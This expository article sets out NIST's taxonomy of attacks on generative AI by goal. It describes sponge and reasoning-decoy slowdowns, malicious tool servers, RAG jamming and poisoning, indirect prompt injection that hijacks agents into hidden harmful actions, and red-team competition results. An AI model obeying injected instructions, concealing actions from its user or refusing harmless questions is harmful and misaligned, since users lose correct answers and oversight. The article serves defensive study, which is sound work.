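# Attacks on generative AI classified by the system property they compromise

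## What does it mean to classify an attack by the property it compromises?

Generative AI systems produce text, images and other media that resemble their training data. Some attackers want to stop others from using a system, some want it to give false answers or act on their behalf, some want information it holds, and some want help that its owner has forbidden it to give. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems, and of defences against these attacks.

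*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on generative AI first by what the attacker wants to break: availability, integrity or privacy. A fourth goal, misuse enablement, is to get around the owner's restrictions. Two attackers who both plant text on a web page therefore fall into different classes if one wants the system to stall and the other wants it to give a false answer.

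### One request and the parts it passes through

Suppose an analyst asks her company's chatbot for the operating cash flow of a firm she follows. The answer depends on work that began with pre-training, in which a developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it scraped from public websites, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The result is a foundation model, which developers can use to build many applications. It can summarise an annual report, but it may also be able to write things its developer does not want it to write.

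Fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller and more select data, comes next. Vassilev and colleagues use InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, as their example. Developers first train the base model on a small, high-quality set of ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers, and a separate reward model is trained to predict their preferences. Finally, developers train the main model to produce text that the reward model scores highly. Safety training uses the same methods to make harmful output less likely. It changes the model's tendencies but does not necessarily remove the underlying capability, so an attacker can hope to bring it back.

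A different company may then build the chatbot. Its developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that goes before the user's input and might describe the model as a concise financial assistant. When the analyst types her question, the application searches a store of documents, finds the firm's quarterly results and adds them to the model's input. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model receives the system prompt, earlier conversation, question and documents as a single run of text, and generates an answer token by token. Software may display that answer or use it to call a tool such as a search engine, a database or an email program. An agent is software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on its output through tools and feeds the results back to the model.

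An attacker can target nearly every part of this chain, but many attacks on systems already in use work because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. The model receives a sentence in a quarterly report as the same kind of input as a sentence in the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Training has a similar problem, because a developer who trains on the open web also trains on whatever an attacker has managed to put there.

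### Attacks on learning and attacks on software

An attacker could also disable the analyst's chatbot by stealing an administrator's password, or read her conversations by exploiting a bug in the web server. Both attacks would work equally well against an online shop. Vassilev and colleagues leave such attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies and cover only those that exploit how the model learns from data and responds to input.

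*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) drew a similar distinction for learning systems that watch a network for signs of hostile traffic. It used "attack" only for an attempt on the learner itself and called an attempt on the computers behind it an "intrusion". The distinction is less clear in practice, as the NIST reports show. The previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), described how common file formats for storing models can run an attacker's code as soon as somebody loads the file. This is an ordinary software flaw, even though the file contains a model. The 2025 edition has no such section, and its treatment of supply chains concentrates on poisoned data and poisoned models. However, the lead author covered the file-format flaw in a talk that year, *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025).

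The same slides separate adversarial risk, which comes from an adversary's deliberate actions, from inherent risk, which covers errors, platform faults and hallucinations (false statements that a model generates without being prompted to). A wrong cash-flow figure is therefore an integrity violation only if somebody set out to cause it, and the scheme does not cover accidental defects. An analyst could not tell from the screen whether the error was deliberate, and an investigator may need some time to find out.

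There is one more reason to treat attacks on learning separately. When engineers find a bug in a web server, they can usually write a patch that closes it. The widely used machine-learning algorithms come with no proof of security, and Vassilev and colleagues describe most defences as empirical: developers adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack may undo them. (The authors contrast this with cryptography, where they say algorithms are often secure in an information-theoretic sense. That is generous to cryptography, most of which rests on unproven assumptions about which computations are hard, but the contrast in maturity is fair.)

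### NIST's five dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the attacker's goal and four other dimensions: the type of system, the stage of the life cycle at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's capabilities and knowledge. In his slides, Vassilev counts only four dimensions in total because he puts the type of system under the heading of learning methods and stages.

System type separates predictive AI, such as a spam filter that classifies messages, from generative AI. Stage refers to when the attacker acts, either during training, which for generative models includes pre-training and fine-tuning, or during deployment, when people use the finished model. The damage often comes later. For example, an attacker who corrupts training data may not see the effect until a company has built a product on the model.

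Capability means what the attacker can control, and Vassilev and colleagues name four kinds for generative AI. Training data control is the ability to insert or alter some of the examples from which the model learns. An attacker can sometimes do this without breaking into anything, because publishers of large datasets sometimes distribute a list of web addresses instead of the content, and anyone who buys some of the listed domains can change what later downloaders receive. Query access is the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, as any customer can. Some providers also let users adjust the randomness of the output or see the probabilities the model assigned to each token, and both can help an attacker. Resource control is the ability to change something the system will read while it runs, such as a web page, a document or an email. Model control is the ability to change the model's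 parameters. Anyone who downloads a model with openly released weights has this ability, and a customer may have a limited form of it through a public fine-tuning service.

Training data control and resource control are easy to confuse because in both cases the attacker may only need to edit a web page. If a developer scrapes the page for training, the edit helps shape the model's parameters and can affect every later user. If the chatbot fetches the page to answer a question, the edit enters the input for that request but does not change the parameters. The 2024 version of the list for generative AI included source code control, the power to alter the learning software or the libraries it uses, which the 2025 version replaced with model control.

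What an attacker knows about a system is separate from what they control. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data, architecture and settings. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the case because it tests a defence against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and uses only the interfaces available to ordinary users, so this kind is the most practical. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker can also make up for missing knowledge of one system by studying another. Vassilev and colleagues report that some inputs researchers found by analysing open-weight models also work on closed models that outsiders can only query. An attacker can therefore develop an attack with white-box access to one model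 and use it with only black-box access to another.

### The four goals

In an availability breakdown, the attacker disrupts a system so that other users or processes lose timely and consistent access to its outputs or functions. For example, an analyst's chatbot might read a web page whose hidden text tells it not to use its search tool. If the chatbot then stops searching, the analyst has lost a function she relied on.

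In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system fail its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker. A planted document might lead the chatbot to report healthy cash flow at a firm that is running out of money. The chatbot responds promptly and its answer looks normal. Much of the danger comes from the analyst's trust in the system, which the attacker exploits.

A privacy compromise gives the attacker unauthorised access to restricted information in the system. That covers training data, details of the model, and anything the model can read while it runs. For example, an assistant with access to a mailbox might read a malicious email and then forward private messages to its sender. NIST uses the word "privacy" for what is usually called "confidentiality" in computer security.

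Misuse enablement means deliberately circumventing technical restrictions that the owner has placed on a system's use. For example, a user might word a request so that a chatbot writes a phishing email it would otherwise refuse to write. The 2024 edition listed "abuse" in its place. Vassilev and colleagues present misuse as an additional category that is especially relevant to generative AI. It fits a little awkwardly with the other categories because the chatbot in this example is available, leaks nothing, and does what the user asked.

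All four definitions in the 2025 edition begin with what the attacker "seeks" to do. Strictly speaking, NIST therefore classifies an attack by the property the attacker wants to compromise, which may differ from the property that is compromised. A failed attack can still be classified by the attacker's goal, and an attack can do damage the attacker never intended, as when an attempt to extract a document only causes the system to hang. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a successful adversary may achieve one or more of the objectives, so the scheme does not require each attack to have exactly one.

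### Where the scheme came from

Three of the four goals come from the standard triad of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Information is confidential if only authorised people can read it, has integrity if nobody can improperly alter it, and is available if authorised people can get it when they need it. The 2024 edition explicitly derives the attacker's objectives from the three corresponding kinds of violation, which analysts consider when they assess the security of any system.

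The triad needed some adjustment for machine learning, because a learning system can fail without anybody altering a file. Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three axes. The first is influence. A causative attack changes the training data, while an exploratory attack only probes the finished learner. The second is specificity, which ranges from attacks on a single target to attacks on any target. The third is the security violation, which they limited to integrity and availability and defined by the classifier's errors. An integrity attack gets hostile traffic classified as normal, while an availability attack causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the system becomes effectively unusable and its administrators may switch it off.

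Confidentiality was not a separate category on that axis, although Barreno and colleagues mentioned attacks that make a learner reveal its internal state. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), which shares three authors with Barreno's paper, Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy violations, in which the adversary obtains information from the learner and so compromises the secrecy or privacy of the system's users. They considered these violations different enough in kind from the other two categories to need separate discussion. Researchers later extended the Berkeley scheme into fuller threat models with explicit assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, as in Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli's 2018 survey of the field.

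NIST began standardising the vocabulary soon afterwards. It issued a draft taxonomy in October 2019 (NIST, 2019) and replaced it in March 2023 with a new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Oprea and Vassilev, 2023). The final version appeared in January 2024 and gave generative AI its own taxonomy, which added the fourth goal. The current edition followed in March 2025. Vassilev describes the report as one that NIST maintains annually, but NIST's page for it still showed no successor in November 2026.

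The meanings of these terms have changed over these twenty years, most clearly for availability. In 2006, a loss of availability meant that a classifier made too many errors to be worth running. In 2024, Vassilev and colleagues still defined an availability attack on predictive AI as an indiscriminate attempt to break down the model's performance, but the 2025 definition is about access. Integrity has also widened, from hostile traffic that gets past a filter to any output or action that serves the attacker. An attack may therefore have a different label in the NIST report than in the older papers.

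### How to read NIST's diagram

Vassilev and colleagues summarize the scheme for generative AI in Figure 2 of the 2025 report. The figure has a separate circle for each of the four goals, with the goal at the centre. The outer ring lists the capabilities an attacker needs to reach that goal, and callouts attached to the ring name the classes of attack that use each capability.

The diagram is read from the inside out, starting with the attacker's goal at the centre of each circle. In the misuse circle, query access on the ring leads to direct prompting, in which the system's primary user attacks it through their own queries. A further callout leads to jailbreaking, which is a specific kind of direct prompting attack. In the same circle, model control leads to fine-tuning circumvention, in which somebody trains the model further to remove its refusals. In the availability circle, resource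 control leads to indirect prompt injection, in which a third party places instructions in content the system will read.

The diagram shows only part of the classification, leaving out the stage of the attack and the attacker's knowledge, which the text covers. It also doesn't show how common, difficult or damaging an attack is, so the number of callouts around a circle doesn't indicate risk. Some names appear around more than one circle because one technique can serve several goals.

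An index at the front of the report presents similar information as a list and gives each entry an identifier. Prompt injection, for example, has the same number wherever it appears, which makes the repetition easier to follow than in the diagram. Oddly, the index has a fifth main heading beside the four goals, supply chain attacks, which describes how an attack arrives rather than what the attacker wants. A company that receives a poisoned model from a supplier still has to find out whether the attacker was targeting its data, its answers or its uptime.

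### A goal is not a technique

Huang and colleagues describe two experiments from before generative AI that show the difference between a goal and a technique. Both used data poisoning, which means inserting or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves.

One attack targeted SpamBayes, a filter that learns from past mail how strongly each word suggests spam. The researchers added messages full of ordinary words to the training mail as examples of spam. The filter then counted those words against any email that contained them and began to hold back legitimate mail. With an initial training set of 10,000 messages, adding a small percentage of attack messages was enough to make the attack highly effective. Huang and colleagues class this as an attack on availability because a user who keeps losing real mail will probably turn the filter off.

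The other experiment targeted a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic across a network and raised an alarm at unusual surges. The researchers injected extra traffic along one route while the detector was training, so that large swings on that route came to look normal. A later flood of traffic there was then much less likely to raise an alarm. When they increased the extra traffic by 5 or 15 per cent a week, the detector's failure rate rose significantly within a few weeks. Slower increases took far longer to work but were harder to notice. This was an attack on integrity because the detector kept running but gave wrong answers about the traffic the attacker wanted to hide.

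The network case also shows that a classification has to specify which system's property was compromised. The denial-of-service flood that the detector missed was a loss of availability for the network's users, but a failure of integrity for the detector. The compromised property may also differ from the attacker's ultimate goal. A spammer breaks a filter so that the recipient will switch it off and see his advertisements.

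We therefore can't tell which property was at stake just from knowing that an attacker poisoned a training set, or how an attacker obtained a document just from knowing that a chatbot leaked it. Some common terms add to the confusion because they specify both a technique and a goal. "Jailbreak", for example, means a direct prompting attack intended to get past restrictions on a model's outputs. If a user instead writes a query to extract the chatbot's system prompt, the technique is still direct prompting, but the goal is a privacy compromise.

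## How can an attacker make a generative AI system unavailable?

An attacker can use up the computing power a system needs to answer people on time, or leave the system running but make its output useless. A conventional denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests, but an attack on a generative model may need far fewer, because one request can require hundreds of times as much computation as another.

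### Why a few long answers slow everyone down

An attacker can reduce a server's capacity by making a language model give longer answers, because the model does a round of computation for every token it generates. Suppose a server produces 10,000 tokens a second in total and an ordinary answer has 500 tokens, so the server can complete 20 answers a second. If an attacker makes 5 per cent of the answers grow to 10,000 tokens, the mean length rises to 975 tokens (0.95 × 500 + 0.05 × 10,000) and the server completes only about 10 answers a second.

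The effect on users depends on how busy the server was. It can still keep up with 8 requests a second, but at 15 it falls behind by almost 5 a second, and after a minute nearly 300 requests are waiting.

More generally, if a share *p* of answers becomes *k* times as long, the mean length is multiplied by 1 + *p*(*k* − 1) and throughput is divided by the same number. In the example, *p* is 0.05 and *k* is 20, which gives 1.95. This formula leaves out memory. A server stores intermediate results for each answer in progress, so long answers also reduce the number it can work on at once, and a real server might lose more than half its capacity. A limit of 2,000 tokens per answer would keep throughput in the example above 17 answers a second.

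### Inputs that cost more than they should

Shumailov and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in "Sponge Examples" (2020), which the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) calls seminal. A sponge example is an input designed to make a model use as much energy or time as possible, and it need not be long. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises the central observation that two inputs of the same size can take very different amounts of time and energy.

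Many values inside a neural network are zero for a typical input, a property called sparsity, and some hardware saves energy by skipping the calculations that involve them. Sponge examples increase energy use partly because they leave fewer zeros, so the hardware can skip fewer calculations. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a later paper on a different kind of network, reports that the original attacks increased energy use and delay roughly 30 times for language models that the attackers could inspect in full. It also reports that in a test on a commercial translation service, a single input raised the response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. The second result is more worrying because the researchers could only query the service.

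*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack into training. An attacker who controls a few of a model's training updates can make it use more energy and respond more slowly to every later input, including users' ordinary questions.

The index in the NIST report by Vassilev and colleagues lists energy-latency attacks only under predictive AI, but the report's diagram for generative AI includes "increased computation" among the attacks on availability. Since then, attackers have become able to increase computation much more, because some models now reason before they answer.

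### Lengthening the reasoning that users don't see

A reasoning model generates intermediate steps before its answer, and providers often hide these steps from users. It tends to generate more of them when a problem looks harder. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, exploited this by planting a decoy problem in a page or document that the model would retrieve. The user asks an ordinary question, the model works through the decoy as well, and the user receives a correct answer with little or no sign of the extra work. The attacker needs control of something the model reads but no access to its internals, and can develop the decoy on a different model. (Vassilev and colleagues describe a cruder version, in which a short injected instruction sets the model a time-consuming task before it answers.)

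Sudoku puzzles make better decoys than problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, even though people find the olympiad problems harder. In a comparison of three models, the sudoku puzzles took 21,080 reasoning tokens on average, while the olympiad problems took 8,923. Kumar and colleagues suggest that reasoning runs longest on tasks with many small steps that the model can check, because the model tries again when a check fails.

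Researchers tested a general-purpose decoy, written without knowledge of the user's question, on nine models. The largest increase came from OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, where average reasoning rose from about 160 tokens to 7,440, a factor of 46. On FreshQA, which supplied much longer documents, the same model went from 570 tokens to 7,150, a factor of 13. The totals under attack were almost the same, so the ratios differ mainly because o1 normally needed so little reasoning for SQuAD. Decoys that the researchers optimised and fitted to the surrounding document had a larger effect, increasing GPT-5's reasoning on FreshQA by a factor of nearly 28.

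In most cases, accuracy did not fall much. o1 still answered every SQuAD question correctly, but Claude 3.7's accuracy on a set of murder mysteries fell from 80 to 66 per cent. Later models were no more resistant. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

The results for coding agents varied widely by product. Decoys in files that the agent read raised average reasoning by a factor of 1.1 to 2.8 in Claude Code, about 4 in Codex, and 10 to 13 in OpenCode, and the finished programs still passed all their tests. (The abstract gives a maximum of 17, but the highest average in the results is 12.7.) *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) extends the idea to robots that read text in their surroundings. A delay is presumably more dangerous in a moving robot than in a chatbot. Text reliably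 slowed the robots only if it made the task appear to need more reasoning.

Kumar and colleagues measured the extra work in tokens rather than seconds, and they describe the attacker's aim as raising the cost of running an application. This may not count as an availability breakdown, which NIST defines by other people's access. If the developer has spare capacity and a large budget, the attack increases the bill without affecting other users. They lose access only if the extra work fills a shared server or exhausts a spending limit. That could happen quickly, though. If 5 per cent of answers became 46 times as long, the server in the earlier example would lose more than two-thirds of its throughput.

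### Agents that keep calling tools

A provider can limit each response to *M* tokens, which also limits how many tokens a decoy can make the model generate. But an agent may generate many responses for a single request, so over *n* rounds the limit rises to *nM* tokens.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a malicious tool server to make an agent do extra work. A tool server is a program that offers functions to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The malicious server withheld the correct result until the agent had made a long series of unnecessary calls, each of which required it to generate a lot of text. The attack works because an agent relies on a tool's own description of how to use it and has no independent way to know how many calls a task should take.

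The researchers tested six models in a simulator. Mistral Large had the largest increase in output, from 87 tokens per query to 57,255, a 658-fold increase. The smallest increase was about 66-fold. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 81,830 tokens on one set of tasks and still completed 96.2 per cent of them as the attacker intended, compared with a success rate of 98.1 per cent when the tool was benign.

These ratios partly reflect the choice of tasks. Each task originally needed a single tool and a single exchange, so normal resource use was tiny, and an agent that already makes dozens of calls would probably show a smaller ratio. The effects on hardware are harder to dismiss. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560, and answers in progress filled 35 to 74 per cent of the memory set aside for them. Zhou and colleagues also ran a harmless workload alongside the attack and reported a substantial loss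 of throughput, which is better evidence of an availability breakdown than a token count.

A tool may be able to make an agent issue excessive calls without misleading it. *OverServe* (2026) includes a status tool that reports truthfully on background work. In another of its examples, a generated combination of tool and prompt led an agent to make 5 calls in quiet conditions and 42 when there was more background activity, 38 of them to check the status. The increase, based on two runs in each condition, was only 8.4 times, but an operator would find it hard to tell the agent from one that was merely inefficient.

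Earlier attacks drove agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions, so the agents often failed their tasks. *Clawdrain* (2026) argues that evaluations rarely separate resource use from task completion and correctness. Without that separation, a reader can't tell whether an attack slowed a system, stopped it from completing tasks or made its output wrong.

### Output that nobody can use

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks that make a whole model unusable from those that block one capability, such as the search tool in the analyst's chatbot. Without the search tool, the chatbot may still answer at full speed from what the model learned in training, so the analyst might not notice the loss until she asks about last week's news.

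Other attacks corrupt the form of the output. Injected text can make a model replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. A person might not notice, but a program that passes the output to another service may fail because the characters no longer match. Injected text can also make the model output an end-of-text marker, so that the user receives an empty reply. A backdoor that makes a model emit gibberish also leaves the user without a usable reply. Vassilev and colleagues present the injection attacks as proofs of concept, and they work only if the model follows instructions in text that it should treat as data.

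### Documents that stop a system answering

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, made a RAG system decline to answer one particular question by adding a single "blocker" document to the collection it searches. They call this jamming. A business owner might use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries, or an employee might use it to hide customer complaints.

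A blocker document has to get into the model's input and then stop the model answering. Getting it in is easy because the search step ranks documents by their similarity to the question, regardless of who wrote them. In tests by Shafran and colleagues, the systems retrieved more than 97 per cent of the blockers for the intended question and none for the other questions tested. To stop the model answering, the researchers altered the document by trial and error to bring the system's response closer to a refusal. The finished text contained no instruction to the model, so defences that look for injected instructions are less likely to catch it.

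The blocker documents jammed between 28 and 73 per cent of the target questions on six fairly small open-weight models, depending on the model, the document collection and the search method. The input still contained the genuine documents, usually four alongside one blocker. A plain instruction to decline often worked better, succeeding up to 90 per cent of the time, but only on models that follow instructions in retrieved text.

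The attacker must predict the exact wording of the question and be able to edit the document repeatedly while querying the system. Finding a blocker took an average of 160 rounds with 32 candidate changes in each, or about 5,000 queries. Blockers transferred poorly between models, and one made for a particular model jammed at most 19 per cent of questions on another of the six. The researchers also attacked larger commercial models directly, with ten questions for each, and jammed three on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Those samples are too small to conclude much from, and the models are now old.

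An attacker can also exploit safety training. Shafran and colleagues designed some blockers to trigger a safety refusal, in which the system declines because its answer might encourage harm. These jammed 31 to 73 per cent of the target questions, about the same as the other blockers, although the count includes any failure to answer, not only safety refusals. Models that scored higher on a safety benchmark were also more vulnerable to jamming. Shafran and colleagues think this is partly because such benchmarks reward reluctance to answer, which jamming attacks exploit.

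Some systems refuse harmless questions even when nobody is attacking them. In the same experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer where the television series *Sex and the City* takes place, because the question triggered a filter for sexually explicit content. An attacker who could put similarly innocent words into a retrieved document might well cause the same refusal when somebody else asks a question. The user would have little reason to suspect an attack, because refusals are common and a refusal makes no claim that the user could check.

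### When does a wrong answer count as a loss of availability?

Shafran and colleagues describe a refusal as neither correct nor incorrect, so jamming seems a clear case of lost availability. General inaccuracy is harder to classify. When they discuss data poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues keep the older usage, which counts any attack that makes a model perform worse in general as an attack on availability. Wang, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives*, also include significantly degraded performance under availability.

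Poisoning can make a model too unreliable to use, which compromises its availability, but each wrong answer also looks like an integrity failure. If an attacker poisons a chatbot so that it gets 40 per cent of financial questions wrong, an analyst who checks a few answers will stop using it and lose a tool, while a colleague who checks nothing may put a false figure in a report.

One way to tell an attack on availability from an attack on integrity is to ask whether it would still succeed if the user knew that the output was bad. Attacks that produce gibberish or empty replies would, because the user still has no answer, so they are attacks on availability. The attack on the spam filter SpamBayes is too, because it depended on users noticing that they were losing mail. Planting a false cash-flow figure is an attack on integrity, because the figure helps the attacker only while the analyst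 believes it. Poisoning the chatbot is an attack on availability if the attacker wants people to abandon it, and on integrity if the attacker wants them to act on its mistakes.

The test fails if the attacker would accept either result. For example, a saboteur may be equally pleased if a competitor's customers leave or if they make bad decisions, so the attack has both goals. The test also works poorly when software uses the output, since there may be no user to notice anything. A program stops working if it rejects lookalike letters in the output, but it may store a corrupted record if it accepts them.

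Jamming can compromise either availability or integrity. A restaurant owner might, for example, suppress reviews that complain about hygiene. If the system then tells a customer that it can't answer her question about hygiene, she knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. If it tells her that it found no complaints, it misleads her, because she may take this as good news. Vassilev and colleagues list the suppression of information sources under integrity.

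A defence against an attack on availability can also damage the system's integrity. Kumar and colleagues tried using a second model to filter irrelevant material out of retrieved documents before they reached the reasoning model. With the filter in place, the general-purpose decoy still made reasoning about six times as long as normal, and accuracy fell from 60 per cent to zero. An investigator would find a system giving wrong answers, although the attacker had only wanted to waste its computation.

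## How can an attacker make the system produce output or take actions that serve the attacker?

An attacker who plants text where a system will read it may be able to make the system give its user a false answer or use its tools for the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues classify both as integrity violations if the system fails to meet its intended objectives and the output serves the attacker.

An accidental error doesn't count as an attack, even if it suits someone. Neither does a correct answer, such as a chatbot repeating the good results a firm has published. The firm gets the output it wants, but the system is working properly.

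The phrase "intended objectives" is ambiguous because a system's owner and its user may intend different things. If a shop's AI assistant recommends the shop's own brand because the owner told it to, the customer gets biased advice, but the assistant has met the owner's objective and nobody has attacked it. The definition also doesn't depend on who is in the right. A photographer who hides text on her website so that AI scrapers mislabel her pictures is an attacker in NIST's terms, although she might reasonably say she is protecting her work.

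### False summaries and promoted products

Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which injected text made a system summarise its sources wrongly, repeat a statement the attacker chose or hide a source. Attackers could use the same methods to spread misleading information, recommend fraudulent products or send people to fake log-in pages.

Some website owners already put instructions for AI systems in their pages. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found instructions to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject, to cite it prominently or to write only positive reviews. If an analyst asks a chatbot to compare three accounting packages and it follows a vendor's instructions, she receives a fluent comparison with citations that recommends the package the vendor chose.

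She might not find the cause even if she opened the page. An attacker can put the instruction in a part of the page that browsers don't display, or encode it so that a person sees only a string of characters. He can also split the attack, so that the text on the first page sends the model to a second page that contains the real instruction.

### Poisoned knowledge bases

An attacker can also target the documents that a RAG system searches. Vassilev and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack in which the attacker adds text to these documents so that the system gives a chosen answer to a chosen question. It works like the jamming attack described earlier, except that the attacker wants the system to give a particular false answer instead of refusing.

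The planted text usually reaches the model alongside genuine documents that contradict it. An attacker who can add several documents can make them agree with one another, so the false answer looks like the majority view. Phantom, a later attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe as a general optimisation framework, needs only one poisoned document, which can serve several objectives.

RAG systems also process documents before the model sees them, typically by cutting them into chunks and discarding those that seem irrelevant. This can separate an injected instruction from the trigger text that makes the model follow it. Neural Exec, an automated search technique, finds triggers that survive both steps, so chunking and filtering aren't dependable defences.

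A poisoned document can falsely state that a firm's cash flow was healthy without containing any instruction. A model that repeats this has summarised its input accurately. But the chatbot as a whole was supposed to give the analyst a true figure, and NIST's definition refers to the system, so the attack still meets that definition. Defences against injected instructions are little help here, as with jamming documents that contain no instruction.

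### How an attacker hijacks an agent

In agent hijacking, the output that serves the attacker is an action. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text that specifies a tool and what to do with it. The agent's software runs the call and adds the contents of the inbox to the model's input.

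One of the messages looks like marketing but contains an instruction from the attacker. The model should treat this instruction as data. If it follows the instruction, its next output is another tool call, which marks an email about a contract deadline as read. The software runs this call too, because it is valid and the agent has permission to manage the inbox. The model then writes a summary that leaves out the deadline email. The user sees an ordinary list of messages and misses the deadline.

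Model developers try to prevent injections by training models to give different sources of text different authority. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) summarises the ranking in several vendors' documents. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, while web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority. An injection succeeds when the model acts on text from one of these lowest-ranked sources as if it came from a higher-ranked one.

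The damage an attacker can do depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can run commands might download and start a malicious program, which gives the attacker a way into the user's computer. An agent that can send email might forward private files, which also compromises privacy. It might also send copies of the malicious message to all the user's contacts. Each recipient's assistant could then send the message to more people, and the injection would spread like a computer worm.

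### How often hijacking works

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, published an early test of agent hijacking, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The test used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces developed at ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters an injected task while performing a legitimate one. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

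The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model using some of the tasks in an office environment, and the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated travel, banking and messaging environments, so the attackers hadn't needed to know much about the setting.

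CAISI also looked at five injected tasks separately, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but success varied widely by task. The agent often ran a malicious script, but carried out the long ransom sequence much less often. The average is a poor guide to risk because it gives these outcomes the same weight as the harmless email.

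When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, the average would have risen to almost 100 per cent. So some combinations of task and attack must have failed nearly every time, while others needed only a few more tries.

The models have changed a great deal since then, and a later public competition tested 13 of them. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. Participants could edit one piece of external data, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent perform a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final response.

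Participants successfully attacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, as the correlation between success rates and scores on a difficult science test was weak and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that users choosing a model need security comparisons separate from capability scores.

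The successful attacks had much in common. One family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The most effective general strategy was to make the injected text resemble the model's own reasoning, which succeeded in 4.3 per cent of attempts. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on every other model between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, whereas none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An attack that works on a strong model will therefore probably work on many weaker ones.

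A skilled attacker could do much better than the success rates Dziemian and colleagues report, because those rates average over every attempt, including those of beginners. It therefore seems too reassuring to call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were within a single turn, as Dziemian and colleagues do. They reason that participants could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. But successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

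### Why rates from different tests can't be compared

Even within this competition, the result depends on what one counts. Participants could watch an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions. After the competition, the researchers also replayed 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model. The measures give very different impressions of the same two models:

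| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Replayed attacks that succeeded | 2.5% | 45% |
| Scenarios broken at least once, out of 37 | 35% | 100% |

The measured success rate also depends on how a test defines success. About 16 per cent of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, but only about half of these also met the conditions for the final response, such as concealment, so a test that ignored those conditions would have reported a rate nearly twice as high. Concealment is important when a user never reads the agent's log, but it hardly matters to a company whose agent has just deleted its files.

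The number of attempts can have an even larger effect. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, relays figures that OpenAI published in October 2026. They put the model's robustness at 99.99 per cent against direct injection and 97.13 per cent against indirect injection, so roughly one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. If that were the chance for each attempt, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 35 per cent of the time. (This is probably too high, since CAISI's results show that repeated attempts aren't independent.)

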